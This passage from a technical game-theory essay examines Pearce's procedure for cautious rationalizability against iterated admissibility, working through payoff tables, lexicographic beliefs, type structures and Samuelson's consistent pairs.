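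Even then, it may depend on a small type structure. The next game adds one strategy for each player to Game 3.

| | l | r | d | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **E** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **V** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

No strategy is strictly dominated. The first round of weak dominance removes V and v, which leaves Game 3. Pearce's procedure then ends with both U and D for Ann and only l for Bob, while iterated admissibility ends with only U for Ann and both l and r for Bob. D is now admissible in the whole game because it does better than U against v.

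Three cautious types are enough to produce Pearce's answer under common cautious belief.

| Type | Primary | Secondary | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | l, b | r 0.1, d 0.8, v 0.1, all with b | U |
| **Ann's a₂** | l, b | r 0.1, d 0.1, v 0.8, all with b | D |
| **Bob's b** | U with a₁ ½, D with a₂ ½ | E with a₁ ½, V with a₁ ½ | l |

In a terminal structure, this no longer works, because some of Bob's types expect V and rationally play d, whereas v is never rational for a cautious Bob. Ann must then consider d before v, so U is better for her than D. Catonini and De Vito prove that a terminal structure always gives the iteratively admissible strategies.

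### Beliefs that would fit

Hammond's test suggests a different kind of belief. Recall that R⁰ contains the rationalizable strategies and that each later set Rᵏ contains what remains after another round of weak dominance and the strict rounds that follow it. A strategy that survives to the last stage n is a best response to some full-support belief ν_q over the other player's strategies in R^q, for every q from 0 to n. Put these beliefs in the order (νₙ, …, ν₀). The strategy is best at every level, so it is lexicographically best under this LPS, which treats the other player's strategies as follows:

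- Strategies that survive the whole procedure have positive probability at the first level.
- Rationalizable strategies that the procedure removes later appear only at lower levels, and the earlier their removal, the lower they first appear.
- Strategies that are not rationalizable have probability zero at every level.

The converse also holds. Suppose a strategy is best under an LPS that gives weight to exactly the other player's rationalizable strategies and covers each R^q before anything outside it. Combining the levels that cover R^q gives a full-support belief over R^q to which the strategy is a best response, so the strategy passes the test at every stage. This is an interpretation of Hammond's formula, not a published theorem about what players believe.

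In Game 3, the beliefs can be very simple.

| Player | Primary | Secondary | Ruled out | Best strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | l | r | d | U, D |
| **Bob** | U ½, D ½ | | E | l |

U and D both give Ann 1 against l and r. If she added d as a third hypothesis, U would be better. Bob gets 1 from l and ½ from r, so adding E at a lower level would not change his choice. Ann's neglect of d still affects him, because it is why he has to consider D.

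These rankings resemble Stahl's lexicographic rationalizability, but Stahl's LPSs give weight to every strategy and separate strategies removed in different rounds. Pearce's stages are coarser. In the larger game, every strategy is rationalizable, so Ann rules nothing out. Pearce's procedure removes v by weak dominance and d in the strict rounds that follow, before reaching R¹, so she may consider v before d and play D. Iterated admissibility removes d one round after v, so under it she must consider d first.

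The closest published theory is in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle* (Battigalli, 1996), which sorts each player's strategies by degree of rationality. A player regards a less rational strategy as infinitely less likely than a more rational one. A strategy has at least k + 1 degrees of rationality if it is a best response to a belief that respects the first k degrees. Different definitions of beliefs and best responses give different procedures, and full-support LPSs give iterated weak dominance. To reproduce Pearce's procedure, the definition would have to alternate between best responses to any belief and best responses to full-support beliefs.

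Battigalli's theory helps to explain the ranking in the game where Ann can burn money. The forward-induction argument that she should not burn it relies on Bob thinking that if she did, she would then play Up rather than Down. Both plans are irrational in the end, but on Battigalli's account Bob has a reason to think the first likelier, because burning the money and playing Up is a best response to some belief, while burning it and playing Down is a best response to none. Pearce's procedure ranks the two plans the same way. Bob considers Keep-Up first, then Burn-Up, then Keep-Down, and never Burn-Down. LL and RL tie against Keep-Up, and LL does better against Burn-Up, so he plays LL.

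Battigalli also warns that a stricter definition of rationality need not leave fewer strategies after the first step, because it changes which strategies the players must then rank lower. In Game 3, for example, requiring Ann to consider d removes D, and Bob is then free to play r.

### Beliefs about rationality and caution

Catonini and De Vito call Stahl's analysis "pre-epistemic" because it cannot express rationality and belief in rationality as events. Neither can the ranking derived from Hammond's formula. For Game 3, however, a type structure can supply the missing beliefs.

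| Type | Primary | Secondary | Best strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a** | l, b | r, b′ | U, D |
| **Bob's b** | U with a ½, D with a ½ | | l |
| **Bob's b′** | U, a | | l, r |

Every strategy in these beliefs is best for the type paired with it. All three types are therefore certain, at every level of their LPSs, that the other player is rational, and they are certain that the other is certain of this. But Ann is not certain that Bob is careful, because she thinks he might be b′, who overlooks D and so has no reason to prefer l to r.

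In Catonini and De Vito's theory with transparent caution, by contrast, the players are certain of each other's caution but not of each other's rationality. If Ann considers a strategy that no cautious and rational Bob would choose, she supposes in their theory that he failed to choose his best strategy, whereas here she supposes that he chose well given what he expected but failed to consider everything.

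One can build a similar structure for every finite two-player game by giving each rationalizable strategy a type that considers the sets Rᵏ for as many stages as the strategy survives. This structure would show only that such beliefs are possible. A full justification would also need conditions on beliefs that yield Pearce's strategies in a terminal structure, stated without mentioning his procedure.

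The epistemic conditions that justify Pearce's procedure would probably be complicated. After the opening strict phase, each stage of the procedure is the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure applied to the remaining strategies. Catonini and De Vito's justification of the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure uses infinitely many orders of weak belief. At the next stage, Pearce's players would have to consider every remaining strategy before any other, which requires something like cautious belief, and then hold another infinite series of weak beliefs. Using cautious belief at every order would be simpler, but it would lead to iterated admissibility within the set of rationalizable strategies. In the larger game, this gives U for Ann and l and r for Bob, which differs from Pearce's answer.

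### Is selective caution reasonable?

Choosing d gives Bob 0 whatever Ann does, so no belief could make it attractive to him. If Ann is certain that he is rational, she has no reason to guard against it. But a rational player can still overlook a possibility, so she may doubt that Bob has considered everything she might do, and this gives her a reason to keep r in mind.

Ignoring d also does not undermine the procedure's own reasoning. Hillas and Samet (2014) object to iterated weak dominance because the reason for an early deletion may no longer hold by the end. This objection does not apply to the layered beliefs, because they keep the rationalizable strategies on which each weak-dominance deletion depends.

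But ruling out every strategy that isn't rationalizable takes much more than confidence in Bob's rationality. In Apt's three-by-three game from the first section, Bob's L is not strictly dominated, and the procedure eliminates it only in the third round. Bob could rationally play L if he were certain that Ann would not play T. Ann can rule L out completely only if she is certain that Bob is certain both that she is rational and that she is certain he is rational. Someone who doubts that Bob has thought of everything could easily doubt this too.

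Ignoring d is even harder to defend if Ann fears that Bob will make a mistake, because he could play d by mistake as easily as r. U never gives her less than D, and it is strictly better if she puts any weight on d. A player who fears mistakes should therefore guard against all of them, and a player who does so never chooses D.

It is also hard to explain why players should be certain of each other's rationality but not of each other's caution. Pearce describes players who are "known" to have both qualities and doesn't distinguish between them. If Ann were equally certain of both in Game 3, she would rule out r as well as d. In Battigalli's two-by-two game, the same certainty would bring back the inclusion-exclusion problem. Pearce's procedure therefore suits players who are sure that everyone will respond well to their beliefs but not quite sure that everyone's beliefs leave nothing out.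 Such players are possible, but they are a special case and not an obvious model of caution in general.

### A fixed point instead of a procedure

One could avoid the question of timing by looking for sets of strategies that justify themselves. Hammond discusses such a condition from Börgers and Samuelson's *"Cautious" Utility Maximization and Iterated Weak Dominance* (1992). With two players, the sets that meet this condition are Samuelson's consistent pairs, in which each set contains exactly the strategies that are admissible given the other.

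In Game 3, the only such pair is the one Pearce's procedure gives. Bob's set can never contain d, so U and D always tie for Ann, and both belong to her set. Bob's only best response to a belief with full support on {U, D} is l. Common knowledge of admissibility in Samuelson's sense therefore justifies keeping D here, because it requires Ann to guard only against strategies in Bob's possible choice sets.

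This does not extend to other games. The larger game has two consistent pairs, {U, V} with {l, r, d} and {D, E} with {l, r, v}, and neither is Pearce's answer. Samuelson's inconsistent game has no such pair.

Ordinary rationalizability avoids these problems because enlarging Bob's set can only add to Ann's best responses. Both players' sets start as the whole game and shrink until they reach the largest solution. With full-support beliefs, enlarging Bob's set can also remove some of Ann's best responses, as adding Right removes Bottom in Battigalli's two-by-two game. The sets may therefore grow again after shrinking, and there may be several solutions or none.

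Pearce guarantees a single answer by never readmitting an eliminated strategy. Bottom, for example, stays out even though it ties with Top once only Left remains. With layered beliefs, Ann has a reason to leave Bottom out, because Right is still her secondary hypothesis and Top does better than Bottom against Right.
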